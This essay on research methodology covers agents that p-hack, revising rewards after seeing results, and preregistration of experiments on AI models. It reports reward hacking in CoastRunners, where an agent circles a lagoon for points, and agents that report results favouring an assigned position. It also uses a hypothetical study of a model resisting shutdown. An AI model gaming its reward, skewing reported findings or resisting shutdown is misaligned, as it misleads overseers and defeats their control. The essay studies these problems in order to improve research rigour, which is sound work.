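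| Data | Agent's p-value significant | Significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three real studies, placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false positives, but it also missed real effects that a test chosen in advance would have found. It also requires many reruns (640 for each analysis in the first row). In 19 of that row's 99 trials, no rerun chose the original analysis again. When that happens, the method gives no estimate, and the researchers count the result as not significant. The method therefore suits a fairly specific question better than a request to find something interesting.

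The method also assumes that the agent selects results in much the same way on the smaller samples as on the full data. A pattern visible in 2,000 people but not in 200 may influence the original choice without influencing any of the reruns, and adding more reruns wouldn't solve this.

Some agents correct their own p-values for the number of tests they ran, but this is no substitute for selective replay. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while selective replay gave 0.053. As in the forking-paths problem, both the number and the choice of tests depended on the data. On smaller samples, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194, and many reruns chose analyses that weren't among the original 26.

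### Can outsiders see the search?

Agents can keep a much fuller record of their work than most people do. Luo and colleagues tested whether such records help a language model find flaws in AI-generated research, half of which was flawed. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting alone, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%, but the model also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects. Logs are therefore useful for finding suspicious cases, but further checks are needed to tell whether those cases are actually flawed.

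A complete log of one run also doesn't show how many other runs there were. If the chat-model team asks an agent 20 times to choose the length penalty and publishes only the best run, the log of that run may look faultless. Selective replay doesn't solve this, because it assumes the team fixed the prompt before seeing the data and corrects only for choices the agent made within the run. The team would have to disclose all 20 runs, or automate the choice among them so that outsiders could rerun that step too.

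Outsiders also need access to the same agent. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's models because the model's developer had withdrawn it. A newer model may not be a good substitute, because agents' behaviour can change quickly. In an earlier study, agents told to favour or oppose immigration tended to report results that supported the position they were given. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

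## When is it right to revise a reward after seeing results?

Selective replay can show that an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results, but not that the choice was wrong. Designers often discover a reward's flaws only by watching a system trained on it, and it would be foolish to keep a bad reward just because it came first.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect racing and added the game to an internal benchmark. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It averaged 20% more points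 than human players, even though it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way.

More training wouldn't have fixed this, because circling earned more points than finishing the course. OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. A designer could also reward progress around the course. If boats trained on a new reward then finish the race, that is good evidence the new reward is better for this game.

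It is much weaker evidence about the training algorithm, especially if the team applies the new standard to runs it has already watched. Suppose a team trained ten boats with a new algorithm and ten with an old one, all on the game's points, and found no difference in points. It then watches the recordings and sees that four boats happened to finish, all of them trained with the new algorithm. If the algorithms were equally good, all four finishers would come from the new one only 4.3% of the time:

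$$\binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.043$$

But the team could also have replaced points with collisions, best lap time or distance covered. With five independent measures, each with a 4.3% chance of favouring the new algorithm this clearly, at least one would do so about 20% of the time. Finishing is still a better measure than points, but the team needs to train more boats to show that the new algorithm is better at finishing.

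The team avoids this problem if it revises the reward but not the definition of success. In *RDA* (2026), for example, a language model revises the reward after seeing training results, but the environment's code contains a separate success condition. A boat going in circles would fail such a condition however the reward was revised.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design gives a more formal reason not to take the first reward too seriously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. From the written reward $\tilde r$, one can then work backwards to what the designer probably wants. In a simplified form, the probability that $r$ is the true reward is

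$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(r)\,\frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_r(r')}}$$

$P(r)$ is how plausible $r$ was beforehand. $V_r(\tilde r)$ is the value, measured by $r$, of the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in the designer's training environment. The sum covers every reward $r'$ the designer could have written, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good one. If $\beta$ is zero, we learn nothing about $r$ from the written reward.

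Take a robot that has to cross a field of grass and dirt. The designer could write "avoid grass", which keeps the robot on the dirt, or "ignore grass", which sends it straight across. The designer writes "avoid grass" and doesn't think about lava, because the field has none. With $\beta = 2$ and three equally plausible candidates for what the designer wants, the formula gives these results:

| What the designer may want | Value of staying on dirt | Value of crossing grass | Chance of writing "avoid grass" | Probability afterwards |
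|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass, lava doesn't matter | 1 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Avoid grass and lava | 1 | 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Cross the grass | 0 | 1 | 12% | 6% |

The written reward makes the third candidate unlikely but doesn't show which of the first two is right, since both lead to the same behaviour on a field without lava. A robot that later meets lava should therefore allow for the possibility that lava is very bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that chose the path with the best worst-case outcome across the plausible rewards. These robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, although both kinds did worse when they relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for something else. The drawback is that such a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

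The method also can't replace revision. It assumes that a written reward works well in training, which is reasonable only if someone has watched the agent and corrected the reward where necessary. The lava appeared only after training, but the boat went wrong in the game it trained on. If we applied the formula to the original game score, we would treat going round in circles as a sign of what the designers wanted.

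Some later versions of the idea also rely on assumptions that don't fit a reward someone rewrote because the previous one failed in the same environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several rewards, each written for a different environment, and assumes the designer wrote each one independently of the others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the written one doesn't depend on the environment. The original formula also treats designers' errors as random, but the experts on the food-and-water grid tended to make the same mistake of rewarding good states without considering how rewards add up.

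### Do people know what they want before they see it?

Inverse reward design assumes that a true reward exists and that the designer "knows implicitly" what it is (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found reason to doubt this. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products or internal systems with language models, and gave them 100 outputs to evaluate. In each output, GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, had them mark outputs as good or bad, and searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

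Participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for instance, first rejected any output in which one of the entities was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were. Another participant, deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

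The researchers conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. One short session with nine people is too little evidence for that, particularly since most of them worked on a task someone else had chosen and might have had firmer criteria for their own products. The researchers suspect that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what the model did, but the study was too short to test this. It does show that experienced people can sincerely change their standards within an hour, even with no result to protect.

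The two kinds of drift call for different responses. If the chat-model team notices that short answers leave out safety warnings and adds a criterion for them, it has learned something about what users need. If it decides that "brief" can mean 300 words because most answers are that long, it may only have got used to the model. The team could make either change sincerely, but the second makes the model look better without making it more useful, unless the team has a separate reason to think 300 words is short enough.

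### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gets more support from facts it predicted than from facts it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then lists the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory, but most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

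The order matters much less if the 99 tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails, a variation Marc Lange used to argue that timing itself doesn't matter. An apparently random list gives us no reason to expect a particular next result, but an obvious pattern does, even if someone noticed it late. Similarly, the case for rewarding a racing boat for finishing doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. A reward with twelve oddly specific exceptions is more suspicious, because each may have been added only to fit a particular run.

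Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the suspicion in terms of overfitting. Fitting a theory to known data is a bad method, they suggest, only when nothing guards against fitting the noise as well. One guard is the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

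Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the chat-model team predicts preference labels from a few features of each answer, then adds five more features after studying the errors. The score is calculated the same way whenever the features were added. If the log-probability of the labels rises by 3, the score falls by 2, so the larger model will probably do worse on new labels. If the log-probability rises by 10, the new features are worth keeping.

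The criterion suits a regression with a handful of terms better than a large neural network. It also counts only the features in the final model, not those the team tried and dropped. Hitchcock and Sober accept that timing is useful evidence when we can't inspect the theories or how people arrived at them, because a successful prediction then gives us some assurance that the theorist didn't overfit. A reader with the full reward, the data and a list of everything the team tried needs that assurance less than a reader who sees only the headline result.

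The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges a claim by whether it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Her example is a class's average test score, calculated from the students' scores. The claim about the average comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly be false if it fits them. By contrast, researchers who compare many features of infant care with many later traits will find some correlations by chance. A hypothesis based on one of those correlations hasn't passed a severe test.

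OpenAI's diagnosis of its boat resembles the class average. The researchers reached it by watching the agent, but they could hardly have seen it circle the lagoon for points if it wasn't doing so. The claim that a new algorithm races better resembles the correlations, because it is based on the most favourable of five measures. Mayo (2025) uses "biasing selection effects" for choices that reduce a test's severity or make it impossible to assess, and includes the choice of test criterion among them. A metric chosen after seeing the results can therefore provide good evidence of a flaw in the old reward but poor evidence for the team's method.

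Mayo also defends some decisions to discard results. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight, and one set of photographs seemed to contradict it. They rejected those photographs because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because they could check the damage separately. The philosopher Robert Hudson replied that there were good historical reasons to question the astronomers' claim that the result was unreliable. Teams that discard an unfavourable metric face the same question of whether they can demonstrate the fault without relying on the result they disliked. Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo's examples rely on two different definitions of severity. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) answered that both express the same idea.

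Bayesians, who assess evidence by how it changes the probability of a hypothesis, have often denied that timing matters. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the "peculiar virtue of prediction" was "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds make it more credible. Colin Howson made a similar argument about theories with free parameters. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. One implies the observed result, while the other has a parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which fits the result. After the result, the first theory has a probability of 91% and the fitted version of the second has 9%. The probabilities would be the same if someone had written down the fitted version years earlier.

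A team still can't ignore how it found its metric. Suppose the chat-model team reports a significant gain, and that a real improvement would always produce one. With one metric, chance alone produces a gain 5% of the time, so a gain is 20 times as likely if the model has really improved. If the team reports the best of ten independent metrics, chance produces a gain 40% of the time, so a gain is only 2.5 times as likely if the model has really improved. A Bayesian reader therefore needs to know about the other nine metrics, but not when the team chose the one it reported.

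The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since neither would accept the best of many undisclosed metrics at face value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the strong claim that prediction is better in itself from the weak claim that it is a sign of something else that matters, such as less overfitting. Keynes and Howson attacked the strong claim, but some of its other critics accept the weak one. The two sides still disagree about how to measure how good a test is. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Mayo's account neglects the research context and how specific a prediction is.

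Choosing late may have one advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that people who build a hypothesis to fit their data had less reason to manipulate those data beforehand. A team that has publicly promised a 5-point gain on a fixed metric, for example, may be tempted to drop an unlucky training run. But this advantage helps little if the team can choose both the runs and the metric after seeing the results.

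### When does a late hypothesis do harm?

*When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) applies these ideas to research practice. In six surveys Rubin collected, an average of 43% of researchers admitted to HARKing at least once. He thinks researchers should always disclose that they built a hypothesis from their results, but that such a hypothesis can still be useful if the evidence is good. For example, someone who tosses a biased coin three times and sees two tails may wrongly conclude that it favours tails. Someone who tosses it 100 times and sees 66 heads also fits their hypothesis to the data, but will probably get the direction right because the data are better.

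Rubin adds that a late hypothesis should be simple and agree with earlier theory and evidence. For rewards, this favours a change such as "count a crash as a failure" over "subtract 0.3 for crashes in the second half of the course, except near the lagoon". It also favours making the change after watching fifty runs rather than two.

Rubin accepts hypotheses retrieved from the literature because the new data can't have shaped them. The same would apply if the chat-model team saw its results and then switched to a length-controlled win rate from an earlier paper, since the team couldn't have tailored that metric to its own model. But it could have picked the metric from twenty published ones because it gave the best result, which would raise the chance of a false positive just as picking from twenty invented metrics would. Rubin recognises this problem and wants researchers to report the published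 hypotheses that failed as well as those that succeeded. He also expects knowledgeable reviewers to notice a biased selection. That seems optimistic for AI evaluations, where a reviewer may know which other metrics exist but can't see how the model scored on them.

### Telling a repair from a rescue

It is right to revise a reward because it is faulty, but not because a favoured method did badly. Researchers can do the second while believing they are doing the first, so good intentions are not enough to tell the two apart.

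A team should have a reason for revising a reward that would hold whatever the results were. For example, a boat-race reward that gives the most points to a boat that never finishes is faulty, even if the team's own algorithm produced that boat. The team can describe the old and new rewards to a colleague who hasn't seen the scores and ask which one fits the task better. Even if each fault it finds is real, the team can still be selective by looking for faults only when its method is losing. It should inspect runs that favour its method as carefully as those that don't. Some of the resulting corrections will probably lower its own scores, just as the repairs to Terminal-Bench lowered some pass rates and raised others.

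The team also has to apply the change to everything it compares. Teachers who change a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays have to go back to the first ones, and Shankar and colleagues suggest the same for people who grade model outputs. If only the metric has changed, the team can rescore all the earlier runs, including the baselines, and publish both sets of scores. If the training reward has changed, rescoring isn't enough, because the baseline never had a chance to learn from the new reward. Suppose the boat team trains ten boats in each of these four ways:

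| Boats that finish, out of ten | Game points as reward | Progress as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 8 |
| New algorithm | 2 | 9 |

The new algorithm with the new reward gains eight boats over the old algorithm with the old reward. In the full table, seven of those come from the reward and at most one comes from the algorithm, which is well within chance.

The team should record each change, with the date, the reason, the results it had already seen, and the scores before and after. Without this record, readers can't distinguish one well-motivated correction from the last of thirty attempts. The team can also write down in advance which results would lead it to change the reward, for example as a staged decision rule in a preregistration.

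Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for this purpose. They were thinking mainly of deployed systems whose effects on society change over time. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which had hundreds of parameters that the company adjusted several times a day. Eventually its data scientists couldn't trace harmful effects back to particular changes. A Reward Report has six sections:

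| Section | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|
| System details | Developer, deployment dates, contact |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, performance metrics, possible failures |
| Institutional interface | People affected, ways to seek redress |
| Implementation | Reward, algorithm, environment, known limitations |
| Evaluation | Test environment, validity of tests, performance standards |
| System maintenance | How often to report, what triggers an update, log of changes |

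The second and last sections are the most useful for judging a late revision. A team that stated its goal before training can't quietly redefine it afterwards, and the log shows when the reward changed. But the outline has no separate entry for rewards tried and rejected before deployment, so a team could complete all six sections and readers still couldn't calculate how much its search inflated the result. To support research claims, the log would have to start with the first training run.

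In a longer version of the paper, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) applied the format to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and gave further examples, including one for DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. They also set up a public repository where others could contribute reports. The examples show that the format suits quite different systems, but not that developers have adopted it. Developers would have to write the reports and keep them up to date themselves, because outsiders can't record changes they don't see.

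## Does preregistration work for experiments on AI models?

A preregistration is public before the results exist, so readers can compare the finished paper with it, which they can't do with a log that developers keep for themselves. Psychologists began preregistering studies in the 2010s, and by 2022 between 7% and 16% of psychology papers were preregistered, according to Pick, Takola and colleagues in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Those papers are enough to give some idea of how well preregistration works in studies of people.

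### The record in psychology and medicine

The strictest form of preregistration is the Registered Report. A journal sends the introduction and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The second figure is implausibly high, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, an unselected set of studies would need an average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 96% to produce it. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that Registered Reports reduce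 publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers choose the format themselves, perhaps for hypotheses they are less sure of, so these reductions may explain only part of the 52-point gap.

The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without early review, is much weaker. Pick and colleagues found only one study that examined it separately. In that study, 69% of results were positive with preregistration and 68% without it. They also cite Brodeur and colleagues, who found that preregistration prevented p-hacking only when it included a specific analysis plan.

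Researchers also often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles in sports science contained hypotheses missing from the plan. Reviewers rarely catch this. The same article cites a study of 201 preregistered papers with public peer reviews, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript.

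The closest parallel to changing a metric late is switching outcomes in medical trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) covers trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. In 56 trials registered in advance, the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one, and in 32 of these (57%) the difference favoured a significant result. Fifteen of the 32 left out a registered outcome that wasn't significant, and 13 introduced a significant new one. Registration didn't stop these researchers from switching outcomes, but it made it possible to count the switches.

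Even experts on preregistration can misreport it. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that new findings replicated well and credited rigorous methods. One of the researchers headed the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. It objected that the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim, although they said they had, and that they had chosen some of these after seeing the data. Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, searched for the preregistrations of the pilot studies and found only a handful (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). A commenter on her post pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and have not been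 retracted. The case can't show how well preregistration works, because the main analyses had no preregistered plan, but it shows that a journal can publish a claim of preregistration without checking it.

### Does a fixed plan make a test better?

Some critics object to preregistration even when researchers follow their plans. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) reject two arguments for it. The strong argument is that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the extra false positives that come from running many tests. In their view, what researchers can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory, and fixing the analysis in advance doesn't improve a poor match. The weak argument is that preregistration encourages researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason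 to expect that writing a plan will lead anyone to a better theory.

If the chat-model team's judges simply like bullet points, the team could follow its plan exactly and get a significant result without making the answers more helpful.

In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues value preregistration mainly because it shows readers which analyses the researchers planned, so they can judge how uncertain each result is. They call it "a plan, not a prison" and tell researchers to depart from it when that improves the study, to disclose every change and, if possible, to report what the original plan would have shown. They warn that even a change that looks small, such as replacing a combined outcome with one of its parts, can raise the false-positive rate.

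Szollosi and colleagues are right that a preregistered metric can be a bad one, but choosing the metric in advance still has a statistical benefit. A team that picks the best of several metrics after seeing the results gets more false positives, however good its theory is. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) makes the fairer criticism that a plan can itself contain a statistical mistake. Departing from such a plan may give a valid result when following it strictly would not. This is a good reason to report both the planned and the revised analysis, as Nosek and colleagues recommend.

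### When the model is already available

Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing metrics to suit the data only if they can't see the data before they commit to a plan. In a study of people, the participants haven't answered when the plan is written. But researchers can query a language model at any time, so they can see its answers before they write the plan.

Suppose a team wants to show that a model resists being switched off. The team tries 50 prompts on Monday, preregisters an experiment on Tuesday using the prompt that produced the most resistance, and runs it on Wednesday. The team registered its plan before collecting the reported data and followed it exactly. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the new run reduces the role of chance in the result. But if the chosen prompt happens to push this particular model towards resistance, it will do so again on Wednesday.

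Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents that covers choices an ordinary form leaves out. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the randomness settings, the limits on length and retries, and how they will handle refusals. If a second model scores the answers, they also record its version and prompt. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support, and they confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

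They also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't consider it misconduct to try fifteen prompts before registering one, since developing a prompt is often part of designing the experiment. But readers need to know about the other fourteen, because the researcher may have kept the fifteenth for giving the expected result.

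The template allows plans with several stages, as long as researchers write the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, they might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word) if its pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if pilot accuracy is above 90%. Researchers who want to show that a finding is robust have to list all the models and prompts they will test and report every result.

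### Is it worth it for a one-dollar experiment?

Horton and colleagues (2023) doubted that preregistration helps much in this kind of research. They argued that it works for traditional experiments because the high cost of each one discourages researchers from running many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

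Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if time and money no longer limit the search, something else must. She compares experiments on AI with reviews of published studies, which researchers can also redo with very little time or money. Registration is widely accepted for such reviews because researchers have so much freedom over which studies and outcomes to include.

Vaccaro makes a good case that experiments on AI models need a safeguard, but registration doesn't make it any harder to run them repeatedly. A researcher can still try many designs in a day and then register the one that gave the desired result. Only disclosing pilot runs counters this, and nobody can easily check that the disclosure is complete. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier.

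Low costs also make it easier for sceptics to rerun an experiment, so some people consider open code a sufficient safeguard. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the version the researchers chose to report, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to test many others. Her better suggestion is to register a full set of models, prompts and settings (a "multiverse"), along with a rule for combining the results. Researchers who can afford to search through many versions can also afford to report them all. At a dollar each, the 2,430 versions in her anchoring simulation would cost less than $2,500.

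### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found a way to restore the missing protection. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the experiment on current models, trying as many versions as needed.
2. Register the final version, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
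3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered experiment on that model.

Researchers can't tune a prompt on a model that hasn't been released. The rule in the second step has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researchers could wait for a convenient model and declare it the first eligible one. The rule might specify certain model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and what happens if a company launches a new family.

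Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so presumably none were. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might want the second day to come out lower, as if a diet programme had started in between. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs.

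The researchers ran each of 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations. Some configurations hinted at the desired answer or included worked examples, while others changed the randomness settings or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least three percentage points above the true value. They then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

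| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Result that counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

They also followed their protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok. With seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, and the researchers added it later for completeness. Adding it made little difference, because all five hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.3, also failed on Grok.

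### What counts as a hack?

The threshold for the food diaries, 53%, is very low. A model choosing at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires 59%, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, and only two of the 184 usable results reached that. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, and report that the protocol also worked well at most other thresholds.

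A hack may fail on the next model because few configurations reach the threshold on any model. In the diary task, 24% of all usable results reached it, and 27% of the hacks worked again on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely to work again than any other. Most of these hacks were probably luck and might also have failed on the same model with new diaries. In the review task, 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks worked again on the next model, so some configurations do seem to influence several models. For instance, presenting ten reviews at once produced false results on three models in a row.

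Committing to one configuration is still much better than searching freely. A researcher who could try all 11 configurations and report the best would have got the false diary result on 15 of 18 usable models, and the false review result on 12 of 19. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so waiting for a newer model isn't enough.

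Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to get around the protocol. If they register the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that has worked on the most models so far, at least 60% of the hacks still fail. If they accept models from only one company, at least 50% fail, though the numbers for each company are small. A researcher could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that works. Registries discourage this by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public.

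The protocol doesn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, testing on the next model detected the effect about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The wait would also have been short, averaging 14.5 days for a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period.

However, both tasks are choices between two labels, and in both, researchers use the language model only to measure something else. The protocol is harder to apply when the model itself is the subject. If one model resists being switched off and the next one doesn't, the first result may be a false positive, or it may be true of the first model. Researchers can use the next model to test a claim about language models in general, but not a claim about the one they studied.

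### What could a team register for a reward?

A team can preregister its search for a reward instead of committing to one reward in advance. The most important things to fix beforehand are the task metric, the candidate rewards, the rule for choosing a reward and a checkpoint, and the amount of tuning each baseline gets. Listing the candidate rewards also shows readers how many chances the team had to get a good result by luck.

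A short plan for the helpful and brief chat model might look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Intended objective | Give people what they need, including safety warnings, without unnecessary words |
| Work so far | Six pilot runs with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1; we dropped values above 0.5 because the answers became curt |
| Task metric | Share of questions on which human judges prefer our model to the baseline, with ties counted as half; we also report average length |
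| Candidate rewards | $s - \lambda \cdot \text{words}/100$, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5; three training runs each |
| Baseline | The same model trained on $s$ alone, with three strengths of the drift penalty $\beta$; three training runs each |
| Choice rule | For each method, keep the setting whose three runs do best on average against the old model on the 500 development questions; always use the last checkpoint |
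| Final test | Retrain both winners three times with new random seeds, pair them up and compare them on 2,000 new questions |
| Success | One-sided p < 0.05, which requires a preference share of about 52% |
| Permitted change | If more than 5% of development answers omit a necessary warning, subtract one point for each omission in both methods and retrain everything |
| Reporting | All 24 planned runs, any extra ones, and every deviation with scores before and after |

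The plan specifies 2,000 questions because a small test would often miss a modest improvement. If judges truly prefer the new model 53% of the time, the model will pass about 85% of the time with 2,000 questions but only 38% of the time with 500. These figures account for random variation in the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, which three pairs of runs are too few to measure well.

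The permitted change lets the team fix one foreseeable fault without deciding afterwards whether the fix suits its results. The team will probably find other faults that it didn't foresee. If the judges turn out to reward bullet points, for example, the team should say so and report a corrected metric next to the registered one. The plan can't prevent such faults, but it records the objective, so readers can compare the metric with it.

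Readers still have to trust the entry on earlier work. But a hidden search takes longer here than in a prompt experiment. If each training run takes a day, as it did for Shao and colleagues, secretly rehearsing the whole plan would take another 24 days on the same machine. Horton and colleagues' objection therefore has less force for rewards than for prompts. The team could also promise to repeat the comparison on the first eligible base model released after registration. This would help expose a reward that works only because of one model's tendencies, such as Qwen's tendency to write code.

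### Preregistration in alignment research

Some alignment researchers already preregister. *Emergent Misalignment* preregistered its larger set of questions. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 1,584 simulated group conversations between AI agents in 16 languages. In the first study, instructing more agents to behave safely reduced a score for "collective pathology" in English but raised it in Japanese. A later study found the Japanese effect only in certain models. Preregistration makes it less likely that Fukui picked the score because it gave a striking result. But it can't show that the score measures anything that deserves the name "pathology", which is the kind of gap Szollosi and colleagues worry about.

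Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, preregistered a survey of at least 30 alignment papers, each to be coded by two people. So far Navaie has published only a pilot of ten papers, coded by one person, and describes it as a partial version of the plan. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

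Others want to make preregistration a requirement. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call a mandate for AI research viable if publishers and reviewers agree to it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to at least ask whether a study was preregistered and, if not, why. She also wants funders to consider making it a condition of grants, as some already do for clinical trials. She cites three psychology studies as evidence that preregistration is working, but one of them is the study that found no difference in positive results.

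The record in psychology suggests that requiring authors only to attach a plan would achieve little. Registered Reports, which require reviewers to approve the plan first and then compare the paper with it, have the best results. AI conferences could adopt that format for studies of rewards, but the review would have to finish while the models are still available.

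## Can held-out tests and corrected statistics do the same job?

A team that never wrote a plan can still test its final model on questions it hasn't used, or correct its p-value for everything it tried. But a held-out test works only while the questions stay held out. Each time the team sees a score, it learns something about those questions that it can use in its next attempt.

### How a hidden test wears out

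Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a Kaggle entrant with no skill at all can climb a leaderboard that scores predictions of hidden labels:

1. Submit many random lists of yes-or-no answers.
2. Note each list's score.
3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

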